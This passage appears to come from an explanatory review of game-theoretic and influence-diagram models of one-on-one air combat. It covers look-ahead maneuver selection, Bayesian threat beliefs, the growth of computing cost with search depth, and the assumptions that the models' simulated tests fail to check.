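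### Why very short steps take the game out of the table

Isaacs's minimax condition holds for two separate aircraft, so in continuous time neither has to randomize. The need for random choices comes from making each aircraft hold a maneuver for a whole step. Over a very short step, the change in score is close to a sum of one part that depends only on A's maneuver and another that depends only on B's. Suppose A's two maneuvers are worth 0 and 1, and B's add 0 and 2:

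| | B's first maneuver | B's second maneuver |
|---|---|---|
| A's first maneuver | 0 | 2 |
| A's second maneuver | 1 | 3 |

A's second maneuver is better by one point whatever B does, so there is a saddle point and neither player needs to randomize. A would make the same choice if it ignored B completely. When the steps are very short, a player who assumes the worst reply and one who assumes the best usually fly the same maneuver. The program then makes little use of game theory and steers toward whatever raises the score fastest.

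### The programs and their results

Austin, Carbone and colleagues (1990) developed the method in *Game theory for automated maneuvering during air-to-air combat* for low-flying aircraft fighting one-on-one over hilly terrain. Their score combines orientation, distance, speed and clearance above the ground. According to Ramírez López and Żbikowski, the method was applied to helicopter combat, each side chose among seven basic maneuvers, and the program searched for the maneuver with the best worst-case outcome instead of computing probabilities. Later researchers reused the list of seven, and one group extended it to eleven for unmanned aircraft.

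A South Korean team published a look-ahead game for a simulated F-16 in 2016. Each aircraft can choose from seven maneuvers, which gives 49 pairs: level flight, pulling up, pushing down, and turning left or right while climbing or descending. The score rewards being behind the opponent, flying near the speed at which the aircraft turns best, and staying within gun range but at a safe distance. The program predicts 0.6 seconds ahead and decides again every 0.6 seconds.

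The team compared three ways of choosing from the table. The security program picks the maneuver with the best worst case. The greedy program picks the one with the best possible score, as if the opponent would cooperate. The counter-greedy program, a reprisal strategy, compares the opponent's latest score with its own predictions to infer which maneuver the opponent flew. If that was the greedy choice, it picks the best reply to another greedy choice. Otherwise, it chooses the way the security program does.

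Each fight lasted 60 seconds and began with identical aircraft meeting head-on, 2 km apart.

| Fight | Share of time with the advantage |
|---|---|
| Security against security | Neither side, 0% |
| Security against greedy | Security, 3% |
| Counter-greedy against greedy | Counter-greedy, 46% |
| Counter-greedy against security | Counter-greedy, 58% |

In the last row, the security program never had the advantage and was at a disadvantage for more than half the fight. Both aircraft had the same performance and a symmetrical start, so a strategy that was secure for the whole fight should have come out even on average. The program guarantees only the score 0.6 seconds later, and a series of these guarantees doesn't guarantee the result of the fight. The team attributes the result to the security program often making the same choice as the greedy one, as it would if the steps were short enough.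 The counter-greedy program can therefore exploit it too. With only one start for each pairing, though, the percentages could depend heavily on a few early decisions.

Ramírez López and Żbikowski tried a wider range of starting conditions in several hundred simulated fights. They replaced the fixed list of maneuvers with a continuous rule for steering relative to the opponent, then divided that rule into 14 options per aircraft, which gave 196 pairs. Their program, Blue, always chose the maneuver with the best worst-case outcome. Its opponent, Red, had three skill levels, at which it picked the maneuver worst for Blue, an average one, or the one best for Blue.

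Against the strongest Red, Blue did about 10 percent worse than its opponent from the same starting conditions. Against the average Red, it earned a mean score of 0.38 from neutral starts, where an even fight would give about zero. It clearly beat the weakest Red from every kind of start, but could have scored higher by being less cautious. Red's skill affected the results much more than a 20 percent difference in thrust and in the limits on angle of attack and roll. Ramírez López and Żbikowski acknowledge that this may be partly because they simplified the model by holding the sum of each aircraft's kinetic and potential energy constant, which makes extra thrust hard to use.

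These experiments mostly measure success with the same score, or the same kind of geometry, that the programs are trying to improve. They show that the programs are good at reaching high-scoring positions, but provide less evidence about who would have won. Some independent evidence comes from NASA's *Computer-automated opponent for manned air-to-air combat simulations*, which describes a real-time program that replaced one of the two pilots in a simulator. Versions with detailed and simple aerodynamic models both competed extremely well against highly trained pilots, so a program can evidently be hard to beat without solving the differential game.

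### What the score misses

The score is only a guess at the value of the full game, based on the geometry at one moment. In the earlier head-on chase between identical fighters, the pursuer could force capture from less than about 2,700 m, so the evader can escape from 2,800 m but not from 2,600 m. Both positions score zero, because bearing and angle-off add up to 180 degrees in each. A calculation from Merz's paths shows that the pursuer needs about six seconds to catch an evader that breaks away at once from 2,600 m. A program that looks 0.6 seconds ahead predicts almost the same scores from both positions, so its scores don't show that the pursuer can force capture from 2,600 m.

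The score is also the same whether two aircraft are flying straight at each other or directly apart. If their weapons can hit a target from the front, the head-on case may end with both aircraft destroyed, while the other may end in a draw.

### Looking further ahead

A longer horizon can lead to a worse choice of maneuver, although Srivastava and Surana call long horizons essential for choosing good ones. The chauffeur game shows how. In the earlier version, with a 300 m/s pursuer and a 400 m capture radius, the pursuer can force capture from everywhere. Suppose the evader is flying tight circles 1,026 m off the pursuer's right wing, at the center of the pursuer's right-turn circle. Suppose also that the program assumes the pursuer holds one maneuver for the whole horizon, and prefers the maneuver that gives the smallest bearing at the end.

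| Horizon | Bearing after turning right | After flying straight | After turning left | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 90° | 106° | 122° | Right |
| 10 s | 90° | 161° | 98° | Right |
| 18 s | 90° | 169° | 2° | Left |
| 22 s | 90° | 171° | 107° | Right |

If the pursuer turns right, it circles the evader forever, so it has to turn away to the left first. A program with an 18-second horizon finds this maneuver, but one with a 22-second horizon misses it, because after 22 seconds the useful moment has passed and the pursuer is pointing the wrong way again.

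The program would avoid this mistake if it could change maneuvers within the horizon, but the table would then become a tree of maneuver sequences. With 49 pairs of maneuvers at every step, ten steps produce about 8 × 10¹⁶ sequences and cover only six seconds at 0.6 seconds per step. A shorter list of maneuvers reduces the number of pairs, which grows with the square of the list's length, but it may leave out the best maneuver. Predictions also become less reliable further ahead. In Ramírez López and Żbikowski's simulation, each fighter knows only its opponent's last three positions.

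Srivastava and Surana search the tree selectively, using Monte Carlo tree search. At each position, the program records how often it has tried each maneuver for each aircraft and the average reward that followed. Both aircraft then choose independently, by taking the maneuver with the highest value of

average reward + c √(ln n / m)

where n is the number of visits to the position, m is the number of times the program has tried that maneuver there, and c sets how strongly it favors maneuvers it has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new position, the program simulates the fight from there, using random maneuvers or a simple rule, and updates the averages along the path. Over many repetitions, most of the computing goes to the promising branches.

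Srivastava and Surana report that the tree search can outperform a matrix game with a short horizon. In their early tests, two identical aircraft maneuvered in two dimensions, with three options each and exact knowledge of each other. The tree search doesn't need a model of the opponent's tactics, because the program chooses for both sides. But to save time, they stop each simulated fight after a fixed number of steps and judge unfinished fights with a score based on angles and distance. Looking further ahead reduces the score's influence but doesn't remove it.

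Karelahti still used a moving horizon for dogfights but built the game from an influence diagram, which also represents the pilot's uncertainty about who threatens whom.

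## How does an influence diagram represent a pilot's maneuver decisions?

The scores in short look-ahead games depend only on geometry, so they are the same for two pilots who disagree about how dangerous a position is or whether a draw is better than mutual destruction. An influence diagram lets an analyst express such judgments as probabilities and utilities. Much of the work on influence diagrams for air combat comes from the Systems Analysis Laboratory at the Helsinki University of Technology, now part of Aalto University, where Kai Virtanen and his colleagues built a series of models between 1998 and 2006.

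### Nodes and arcs

An influence diagram is a graph of nodes joined by arrows, called arcs, that never form a loop. Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy describe three kinds of node in *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*. Rectangles are decision nodes, which hold the available options. Ovals are chance nodes, which hold uncertain quantities and their probabilities. Diamonds are utility nodes, which hold a number for how much the decision-maker values each result. The air combat models also use deterministic nodes for quantities that follow exactly from others, such as the distance between two known positions.

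The meaning of an arc from one node to another depends on the type of the second node. If the second is a chance node, its probabilities depend on the first. If it is a deterministic or utility node, its value is calculated from the first. If it is a decision node, the decision-maker knows the value of the first when choosing.

Suppose pilot A must decide whether to turn toward B or keep his distance, without knowing whether B has seen him. Turning in has a utility of 0.9 if B hasn't seen him and 0.1 if B has. Keeping his distance has a utility of 0.6 either way. If both possibilities are equally likely, turning in averages 0.5, so A should keep his distance. Turning in is better only if the probability that B hasn't seen him exceeds 0.625.

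If A has a sensor that reveals whether B has seen him, the diagram gains one arc, from the chance node to the decision node. A turns in when B hasn't seen him and otherwise stays away. This averages 0.75, so the sensor is worth 0.15 to him. The method arose from questions like this. According to Bielza and colleagues, analysts at the Stanford Research Institute first used influence diagrams in 1973 to try to measure the value of the US Defense Intelligence Agency's information, in a project for the agency on political conflicts in the Persian Gulf.

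An influence diagram shows only what depends on what. The analyst then has to choose a formula for each dependence and the numbers in the formulas. Karelahti (2007), in *Modeling and on-line solution of air combat optimization problems and games*, calls these the levels of relation, function and number, and points out that people without training in decision analysis can understand the diagrams. Pilots can therefore help to build them.

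### From one decision to two pilots

The Helsinki group first modeled a single decision by one pilot. In *Modeling Pilot Decision Making by an Influence Diagram*, Virtanen, Raivio and Hämäläinen (1998) gave each maneuver a set of combat situations that might follow, with a probability and a utility for each, so every maneuver has a probability distribution of utility. The journal version, *Decision Theoretical Approach to Pilot Simulation* (1999), describes the same approach. In the example above, turning in has an even chance of yielding 0.9 or 0.1, while keeping away yields a certain 0.6, and a pilot may care about that difference in risk as well as the averages. The group also varied the inputs to see which affected the decision most, and used Bayesian reasoning to estimate the effect of new sensor information.

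A good first maneuver often depends on what the pilot plans to do next, so the group extended the diagram to a series of decisions, first in *Modeling Pilot´s Sequential Maneuvering Decisions by a Multistage Influence Diagram* (2001) and then in a 2004 journal article. According to Karelahti, the 2004 article solved the whole series at once as an open-loop schedule and compared it with a moving-horizon solution. These models still had only one decision-maker. The analyst fixed the opponent's path in advance, so the plan had the same weakness as the planned interception in the 5 km example.

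The group addressed the two-pilot problem in *An influence diagram approach to one-on-one air combat* (2002). Karelahti describes a 2003 version that joined two one-pilot diagrams, included the motion of both aircraft, and had a horizon of one decision. Virtanen, Karelahti and Raivio (2006) extended the horizon to several decisions in *Modeling Air Combat by a Moving Horizon Influence Diagram Game*.

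Computer scientists had developed multi-agent influence diagrams for problems with several decision-makers, but Karelahti considered them unsuitable for a dogfight. Bergdahl (2013) explains why in *Modeling Air Combat with Influence Diagrams*, a Linköping University thesis supported by the aircraft maker Saab. The standard solution method for these diagrams saves work by solving parts of the diagram separately. A dogfight has no separate parts to solve, because the best current maneuver depends on later maneuvers, and the current maneuver can change every later position and belief.

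### One stage of the game

Bergdahl rebuilt the 2006 game with its formulas for beliefs and utilities. Each player has the same six nodes at every stage.

| Node | Kind | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Maneuver | Decision | The control settings for the next stage |
| State | Deterministic | The aircraft's position, speed and direction of flight |
| Combat state | Deterministic | Bearing, angle-off and distance |
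| Threat situation | Chance | Probabilities of four kinds of situation |
| Situation evaluation | Utility | How good the geometry is in each situation |
| Overall evaluation | Utility | The total over all stages, weighted by the probabilities |

The program first moves both aircraft by calculating the rates of change from the point-mass equations, multiplying them by the length of the stage, and adding the result to the old state. In Bergdahl's version the controls are throttle, bank angle and load factor. At each stage a pilot can set the throttle to zero, half or full, change the bank angle by 90 degrees either way or leave it, and change the load factor by 1 either way or leave it. A pilot in straight, level flight therefore needs eight stages to build up to 9 g. The three controls together give 27 choices, although the limits on the controls rule some of them out.

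The program then calculates the bearing, angle-off and distance from the two new states. Up to this point nothing is uncertain. The uncertainty enters with the threat situation, which can be one of four kinds:

- neutral, when the aircraft are far apart or flying away from each other
- advantage, when A is close behind B
- disadvantage, when B is close behind A
- mutual disadvantage, when they are close and heading toward each other

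A knows exactly where B is, and the probabilities describe only how A classifies the situation. A later model for teams of unmanned aircraft, *Maneuver decision for cooperative close range air combat* (2017), adds uncertainty about the opponent's state because perfect information about an opponent is impossible to obtain. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard way of estimating a moving object's state from imperfect measurements.

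### How the pilot's beliefs change

For each situation, the model assumes that some geometries are more typical than others. If A has the advantage, for example, the bearing, angle-off and distance are all likely to be small. The formulas are straight lines. Let q be an angle divided by 180 degrees, or the distance divided by the maximum distance D, and let a be a number that sets how steep the lines are. Then each quantity contributes one of three factors:

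falling factor = 1 + a/2 − aq

rising factor = 1 − a/2 + aq

constant factor = 1

A falling factor means that small values are typical of the situation, and a rising factor means that large values are typical. The likelihood of the geometry in each situation is the product of its three factors. Multiplying them treats bearing, angle-off and distance as independent once the situation is known. The full formulas also divide by constants, which cancel in the next step.

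Bayes' rule then multiplies each old probability by the corresponding likelihood and divides by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

new probability of situation j = (old probability of j × likelihood in j) / (sum of the same product over all four situations)

In an example with the 2006 values, a = 0.1 and D = 10,000 m, A is 1,000 m from B with a bearing of 30 degrees and an angle-off of 30 degrees. A is behind B and pointing roughly at it. Each of the four situations starts with a probability of 0.25.

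| Situation | Bearing | Angle-off | Distance | Likelihood | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.967 | 1.033 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.242 |
| Advantage | 1.033 | 1.033 | 1.040 | 1.110 | 0.270 |
| Disadvantage | 0.967 | 0.967 | 1.040 | 0.972 | 0.236 |
| Mutual disadvantage | 1.033 | 0.967 | 1.040 | 1.039 | 0.252 |

The probability of advantage has risen only from 0.25 to 0.27. Each stage starts from the probabilities computed at the previous one, so the evidence adds up. After 30 stages with the same geometry, the probability of advantage is about 0.84.

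Because the belief changes slowly, A doesn't switch tactics with every brief change in geometry, but the belief can also lag far behind events. In Bergdahl's version, a player wins as soon as the bearing is at most 30 degrees and the distance at most 1,000 m, whatever the angle-off. The position in the table just meets these limits, so a pilot could win while believing he had only a 27 percent chance of having the advantage.

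New evidence also takes a long time to outweigh old evidence. Suppose the weapon limits are tighter, so that the fight continues, and after those 30 stages B gets behind A in the mirror-image position. A then needs another 30 stages to consider disadvantage as likely as advantage. Bergdahl found that in some cases the players had no real chance to change their minds with a = 0.1, so he lowered it to 0.08. With his settings, which also include a larger D of 12,000 m, the first 30 stages raise the probability of advantage to only 0.76. But cancelling them still takes 30 mirror-image stages, because the lower value weakens the new evidence as much as the old.

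The result also depends on how often the program updates the beliefs. If A holds the same position for the same length of time but the program makes 15 updates instead of 30, the probability of advantage reaches only 0.59. The pilot learns almost nothing new from a second look at an unchanged position, but the program applies Bayes' rule as if each look were fresh evidence. The modeler therefore has to choose the steepness and the length of a stage together.

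### From beliefs to pursuit or evasion

The utilities determine how the pilot acts on these beliefs. In each situation, bearing, angle-off and distance each get a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the weights on these scores add up to 1.

| Situation | Weight of bearing | Weight of angle-off | Weight of distance | What the pilot wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | To close in and point at the opponent |
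| Advantage | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | To close in and point at the opponent |
| Disadvantage | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | To get off the opponent's nose and open the distance |
| Mutual disadvantage, aggressive pilot | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | The same as in a neutral situation |
| Mutual disadvantage, cautious pilot | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | To turn away and open the distance |

The aggressive pilot prefers mutual destruction to a draw, and the cautious pilot prefers a draw.

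The weights determine how much distance a pilot would trade for one degree of angle. With D at 10,000 m, a pilot who is sure of his advantage gains as much from reducing the bearing by one degree as from closing the distance by about 24 m. A pilot who is sure he is at a disadvantage would give up about 130 m of separation to get one degree farther off the opponent's nose. An experienced pilot can examine these trade-offs and disagree with them.

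In the position from the table, an aggressive pilot's utility is 0.88 in every situation except disadvantage, where it is 0.61. Weighting these by the new probabilities gives an expected utility of 0.82. The program adds up the expected utilities over the stages it looks ahead.

Nobody has to tell the pilot when to stop pursuing. For the aggressive pilot, closing the distance raises the utility in three situations, with a weight of 0.7, and lowers it in the fourth, with a weight of 0.3. On average he therefore wants to close in until the probability of disadvantage exceeds 0.7. With B 1,000 m behind him in the mirror-image position, that takes 21 stages from even beliefs, and 48 if he has just spent 30 stages with the advantage. (This ignores the small effect of distance on the beliefs themselves.)

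Preferences matter most when the two aircraft approach each other. Suppose the bearing is 30 degrees, the angle-off is 150 degrees, the distance is 1,000 m, and beliefs start out even. If the geometry stays the same, a cautious pilot begins to prefer more distance after four stages. An aggressive pilot with the same aircraft and beliefs never does. The combat games of Heymann and colleagues assume how a pilot ranks a draw against mutual destruction, whereas the influence diagram records that ranking in one row of a table, which can differ between pilots.

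### Choosing the controls

With 27 options for each pilot, the program has 729 pairs of choices to consider at every stage. Each pair leads to one new position, which each pilot evaluates with his own beliefs and utilities. The two evaluations need not add up to zero, so Virtanen and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither pilot gains by changing only his own.

A small example with two options each shows how this works. The numbers are expected utilities.

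| | B climbs | B dives |
|---|---|---|
| A turns harder | A 0.6, B 0.5 | A 0.5, B 0.7 |
| A eases the turn | A 0.8, B 0.4 | A 0.4, B 0.6 |

B does better by diving whichever row A picks. Knowing this, A should turn harder, which gives him 0.5 instead of 0.4. This pair of choices is the only Nash equilibrium. Other tables can have several equilibria, or none unless the pilots choose at random, and the program then needs another rule.

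Bergdahl used a simpler method when looking one step ahead. Each player treats all of the opponent's options as equally likely and picks the control with the best average. In this table, A would expect 0.55 from turning harder and 0.6 from easing the turn. He would ease the turn, B would dive, and A would get 0.4. A can avoid this mistake by playing the equilibrium, but only if he has B's utilities right. If B preferred to climb, easing the turn would be the better choice.

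To plan several stages ahead, the program first solves the tables for the last stage, one for every position that could arise. It then works backward, using each stage's results to fill in the tables for the stage before. This gives each player a rule that covers every position within the horizon, so a pilot's plan for the second stage can depend on what the opponent did in the first. Karelahti notes that moving-horizon methods more commonly plan a fixed schedule over the horizon.

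### Compared with a barrier

A barrier depends on each pilot having a fixed role as pursuer or evader. In the opening lecture of his thesis defence, Virtanen (2005) gave these fixed roles as the reason for moving beyond pursuit-evasion games. In the influence diagram game, a pilot with mixed beliefs partly pursues and partly evades. Karelahti adds that the game doesn't need separate calculations of who can win and how each side should fly, because the beliefs and utilities account for both.

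The method also works with almost any model of the aircraft, because the program only has to simulate short flights forward in time. Bergdahl didn't have the tabulated data that the 2006 equations of motion required, so he took different equations from a similar study and kept the rest of the game. Anyone who changed the equations for a barrier would have to find its singular surfaces again.

An analyst can also trace a decision back through the diagram, from the chosen control to the predicted geometry, the probabilities and the weights, which makes mistakes easier to find. For example, Bergdahl explains that a pilot at a disadvantage should want a small angle-off, meaning that the opponent's nose points away from him. But the formula in Bergdahl's table of utilities gives the highest score to a large angle-off, which would reward the pilot for staying in front of the opponent's gun. A reader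 can find this mismatch by comparing the formula with the text. The formula is probably the mistake, because the explanation agrees with the likelihoods.

In exchange, the method gives up the barrier's guarantee against every possible opponent. A pilot who follows the influence diagram game makes the best choice over a short horizon, given the beliefs and utilities that the analyst assigned to him and his opponent. If any of these are wrong, the calculation still produces an equilibrium, but for a fight that differs from the real one. *A Language for Modeling Agents' Decision Making Processes in Games* (2003) shows how to compute what players do when they act rationally according to their own model, which may not match the real world, and how much a player loses by using a wrong model. In the table above, A's mistaken assumption that B chooses at random lowers his payoff by 0.1.

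The structure of the 2006 model does not show that its particular numbers are right. Bergdahl doubted the straight-line likelihoods and suggested that a quantity such as bearing should perhaps have more weight when it reveals more about the situation. Real pilots may also not do what the model calculates. Lee and Wolpert (2011), in *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters*, also combine probability networks with game theory, but to predict how pilots behave when two aircraft come dangerously close. They note that pilots vary widely in how they respond to a collision-avoidance system and rarely carry out its recommended maneuvers perfectly. The Helsinki model has no node for such errors, so its pilots always fly the control they choose.

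Virtanen said in the same lecture that truly optimal air combat tactics "are, and will be, unobtainable", and that his thesis could not settle whether the models improve anyone's understanding of air combat. But he claimed to have found new ways of treating uncertainty, a subject he said the air combat literature had almost totally ignored.

Some later work from the same laboratory leaves more of the judgment to a person. In *Moving decision horizon multi-criteria approach to planning of air combat tactics*, Laine (2023) again models a single decision-maker and an opponent with fixed behavior. The program looks a few steps ahead, ranks the combinations of options by weighted criteria and suggests the best one, which the user can accept or change. Laine then varies the opponent's behavior to find where the resulting rules stop working, which is one way to measure how much a plan depends on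 the assumed opponent.

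## How did the influence-diagram game perform, and how much computing did it need?

Virtanen, Karelahti and Raivio tested their 2006 game in three simulated examples. With a one-step lookahead, the program computed each control in about a hundredth of a second, fast enough for a real fight. With a three-step lookahead, each decision took about half an hour, although three steps cover only 2.1 seconds of flight.

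### The three examples of 2006

In the first example, the more agile aircraft starts as the pursued one, turns the fight around and wins. This takes 21.0 seconds when the program looks one step ahead, 24.5 seconds with two steps and 23.1 seconds with three. At one decision every 0.7 seconds, the fights last 30, 35 and 33 decisions. Looking further ahead didn't speed up the win, perhaps because the losing pilot also planned further ahead. (The summary of Karelahti's dissertation gives 21 seconds for the three-step fight, which is the article's figure for one step.)

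The second example starts the fight from seven different headings, and a longer horizon had mixed effects. Karelahti concludes that it usually seems to benefit the more agile player, but Bergdahl read the same article as suggesting that it benefits the less agile one. Seven headings are too few to establish which player it benefits.

The third example varies a, the steepness of the likelihood formulas. With a = 0.1, a pilot close behind his opponent needs 30 stages, or 21 seconds, to become 84 percent sure of his advantage, which is as long as the shortest fight in the first example. With a = 0.5, he needs six stages, or 4.2 seconds.

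Virtanen and colleagues chose all the parameters themselves, including the steepness, the utility weights and the limits on the aircraft. Their laboratory worked with the Finnish Air Force, but the article reports no test against pilots. The examples show that the game produces sensible-looking fights when it flies both aircraft, but not whether it would beat another opponent. NASA had at least begun to test this with its program that replaced a pilot in a simulator.

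### What each added step costs

Each position has 27 × 27 = 729 possible control pairs, so each added step multiplies the number of possible sequences by 729. Virtanen and colleagues measured the run time per decision on a 1.4 GHz computer.

| Steps ahead | Flight time covered | Sequences of control pairs | Run time per decision | Compared with the 0.7 s available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 s | 729 | 0.0095 s | 74 times faster than necessary |
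| 2 | 1.4 s | 531,441 | 3.62 s | 5 times too slow |
| 3 | 2.1 s | 387 million | 1,890 s | 2,700 times too slow |

Adding a second step multiplied the run time by about 380, and adding a third multiplied it by about 520 more. Both factors are below 729, presumably in part because the control limits rule out some options. The computation grows exponentially with the number of steps, rather than with the number of state variables as it does on a value grid.

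The article doesn't extrapolate these times to faster machines, but a computer 10,000 times faster would finish three steps in about 0.2 seconds, well within the time available. Four steps would still take between 70 and 100 seconds if the run time kept growing at the same rate. Looking four steps, or 2.8 seconds, ahead in real time would require a computer more than a million times faster than the one used in 2006.

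Virtanen and colleagues remark that faster computers alone will hardly deepen the search. They defend the method because searching one step ahead already yields plausible choices in real time. Karelahti also calls the computation times feasible for real-time use, but on that computer this was true only of the one-step version. A computer only about five times faster would have run the two-step version in real time.

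Karelahti suggests another way to lengthen the horizon, particularly for longer-range missile fights. Each option could be a preprogrammed sequence of controls instead of a single setting. If every sequence lasted five stages, one step of look-ahead would cover 3.5 seconds and still involve only 729 pairs. Within the plan, however, the modeled pilots could choose a new option only every 3.5 seconds, so the program might miss maneuvers that require a change in between.

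### A cheaper search

Bergdahl's 2013 version uses a different shortcut. At each step, the program compares all 27 options for each player, then assumes that the opponent will fly the opponent's best-looking option. It continues the search from only the 27 resulting positions instead of all 729. A three-step search therefore evaluates about 550,000 positions per player instead of about 390 million.

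A fight of 100 time steps, with both players looking three steps ahead, took 1 minute 31 seconds to compute. Each time step was one second long, so the program ran at about the speed of the fight. With five steps of look-ahead, 100 time steps took 12 hours, 37 minutes and 31 seconds. This was about 500 times as long, or a factor of about 22 for each added step.

Even this growth soon makes computing times impractical. Bergdahl gave up on six steps because a fight took more than 24 hours; at the same growth rate, 100 time steps would take about 12 days. Finer controls also add computing time. When he let the pilots also bank by 45 degrees, a three-step fight took seven times as long. He had not used parallel processing, which would be the obvious way to speed up the program.

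The shortcut makes the plan depend on one forecast of the opponent. If the opponent does something else, the later steps of the plan are for a position that never arises. Bergdahl measured how often such forecasts fail, using a version in which each player assumes that the other will choose his own best option. The players predicted each other's controls perfectly when looking one step ahead, but about 10% of their predictions were wrong with two steps and about 20% with three.

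### Bergdahl's test fights

Bergdahl tested the program from starting positions with one aircraft chasing the other, the two flying side by side, or the two meeting head-on. He varied altitude, speed and distance, and ran most of these tests with three steps of look-ahead on both sides.

Some results look right: from equal altitude and speed, the chasing aircraft usually caught the other within 23 time steps, and a chased aircraft that started higher or faster usually escaped. But the captures from an equal start partly reflect the pilots' starting beliefs. Each pilot began by considering all four threat situations equally likely, so the chased pilot sometimes turned toward his pursuer. When Bergdahl instead started the chased pilot 70 percent sure that he was at a disadvantage, and the pursuer 70 percent sure that he had the advantage, the chased aircraft avoided capture until the 300-step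 time limit.

The starting beliefs may also explain why many evenly matched fights ended in mutual destruction. In Bergdahl's worked example, both pilots have the cautious utilities and so prefer a draw to dying together. But when two aircraft flew head-on at 240 m/s from 5 km apart, each came within the other's weapon limits after nine time steps, about as soon as if neither had turned. By calculation from the formulas, a cautious pilot in this approach starts to prefer more distance only after about four steps, when the aircraft are roughly 3 km apart. The load factor can rise by only 1 g per step, so he then has little time to turn away.

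The worked example also confirms that the odd angle-off formula in the thesis's table of utilities is a misprint. The example's disadvantage utility of 0.753 is possible only if a small angle-off scores high, whereas the printed formula would give about 0.07. The program evidently used the correct formula, so the misprint doesn't undermine the test results.

Other results are harder to accept. In one chase, the pursued aircraft started 3 km below its pursuer and flew into the ground. The same aircraft won when both sides had the extra 45-degree bank angles, a small change to the list of controls. In another chase, the pursuer started 6 km higher and soon became the pursued. Bergdahl thinks it probably dived past its target and came out in front.

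Swapping the starting conditions of two identical aircraft should also swap the result, but in several cases it didn't. Bergdahl traced part of the problem to a backup routine that takes over when every available control would break a limit, such as the minimum speed. The routine ignores the opponent and can give both aircraft the same bank angle where a symmetrical fight requires opposite ones.

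He concludes that the model is robust, or could be made so with more control options. The crashes and asymmetries support only the second claim, and the run time makes it hard to add those options.

### Looking further, and guessing the opponent

Bergdahl also let players with different horizons, from one to five steps, fight each other. The result depended mostly on the start:

- In the chases, the pursuer won all but two of the fights, whatever the horizons.
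- From a side-by-side start, a player looking five steps ahead beat every player with a shorter horizon.
- From a head-on start, five steps almost guaranteed a loss against a shorter horizon.

When the horizons were shorter but unequal, fights from the last two starts often ended in a draw, with the player with the shorter horizon in the better position. Bergdahl concluded that a good starting position matters far more than the number of steps. His comparison of the controls players planned with those they later flew offers one reason why a longer search can fail to help. In the chase and the head-on fight, the gap between the two grew with each step ahead.

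In this program, a player that looks only one step ahead can make plausible turns but has no basis for choosing its throttle setting. The program calculates each new position from the old speed, so a change of throttle affects the speed after one step but the position only after two. Since the utilities depend on position and direction, they are the same for every throttle setting after one step. In one of the two chases that the pursuer failed to win, it looked only one step ahead, and the other aircraft used more throttle and flew out of range.

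In a last set of tests, all with three steps, Bergdahl compared three assumptions about the opponent. A player could treat all of the opponent's options as equally likely, expect the opponent to choose his own best option, or give more weight to options that gain height or speed.

| Start | What happened |
|---|---|
| Chase | The pursued aircraft escaped whenever its pilot treated all options as equally likely, and lost otherwise |
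| Side by side | Expecting the opponent's best option gave an advantage over the other two assumptions |
| Head-on | Expecting the opponent's best option led to a worse position than either of the other two |

Even the clear result in the chase disappeared when Bergdahl changed the horizons. He calls the second assumption "min-max", but it isn't a worst-case calculation like the one in a zero-sum game. Two cautious pilots heading toward each other both want more distance, so the best option for one need not be the worst for the other. A player who uses this assumption is guessing the opponent's preferences and has no guarantee if the guess is wrong.

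### Later influence-diagram models

*Autonomous air combat maneuver decision using Bayesian inference and moving horizon optimization* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2018) keeps the short horizon and also uses four threat situations, but its likelihoods are much sharper. The likelihood of a pilot's advantage drops to zero as soon as either of the two angles exceeds 90 degrees or the distance exceeds a set limit. Beliefs can then change in a single step instead of lagging for 20 seconds. But if a program carries its beliefs forward from stage to stage, as the 2006 game does, a situation whose probability reaches zero can never become likely again. Sharp likelihoods therefore work only if the program starts afresh at each decision or keeps every probability above zero.

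Guo, Zhang and colleagues, in *UAV Air Combat Algorithm Based on Bayesian Probability Model*, use an influence diagram to analyze a duel between unmanned aircraft. Their program uses Bayes' rule to predict the combat situation and bases its decisions on that prediction.

Other work extends the method to teams, where the number of combinations grows even faster. If four aircraft each have 27 options, a single step has 27⁴ = 531,441 combinations, as many as two steps of a duel. At the speed of the 2006 program, one decision would take about 3.6 seconds. *Application of multistage influence diagram game theory for multiple cooperative air combat* avoids this by dividing a large fight into small groups and then into duels, but it still needs a moving horizon because each duel takes so much computing. *Research on Maneuvering Decision for Multi-fighter Cooperative Air Combat* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues,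 2009) divides the fight in the same way and simulates two aircraft against two. Two separate duels have only 1,458 control pairs per step, but a pilot planning his own duel doesn't consider how his maneuvers affect the other one.

*Maneuver decision for cooperative close range air combat* (2017) also relies on a moving horizon to run its model for unmanned aircraft in real time, and reports that its cooperative strategy performed better in simulation. As with the 2006 examples, the designers tested their models in simulations they had built themselves.

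## Which assumptions of the models fail in a real engagement?

Most of the tests described so far ran the models in simulations built on the models' own assumptions, so they can't show what happens when an assumption is false. Two-target games and influence diagrams dropped the assumption that the pursuer and evader have fixed roles. The table lists the other assumptions. Each has a repair, but most repairs depend on another assumption being true.

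| Assumption | Models that need it | What goes wrong without it | Repair | Price of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides see the full state | Nearly all | The feedback rule has no state to work from | Estimate the state and the opponent's estimate of it | No general solution, and tractable versions are linear |
| The opponent plays well for a known payoff | Games with a Nash equilibrium | The equilibrium belongs to a different fight | Beliefs about the opponent | No guarantee against opponents outside the list |
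| The aircraft data are right | All | A guaranteed capture may be impossible | Assume a better opponent than expected | Fewer positions with a guarantee |
| Speed is constant and the fight is flat | Homicidal chauffeur, two cars | Speed advantages disappear during the chase | Point-mass model | Nine states instead of two or three |
| A hit is certain inside the target set | Pursuit and two-target games | The first aircraft in position may still lose | Hit probabilities | More weapon data, and a weight for survival |
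| The payoff covers everything that matters | All | The program may recommend a shot that nobody should take | Constraints and human decisions | A person needs time to decide |

### When one side loses sight of the other

A player who doesn't know the state can't use a feedback strategy. Hanlon studied a simple form of this problem with his fighter and surveillance aircraft. He limited the fighter pilot's vision to 700 m, which is short but possible in haze. Beyond that distance the pilot knows nothing about the surveillance aircraft, whose crew can always see the fighter.

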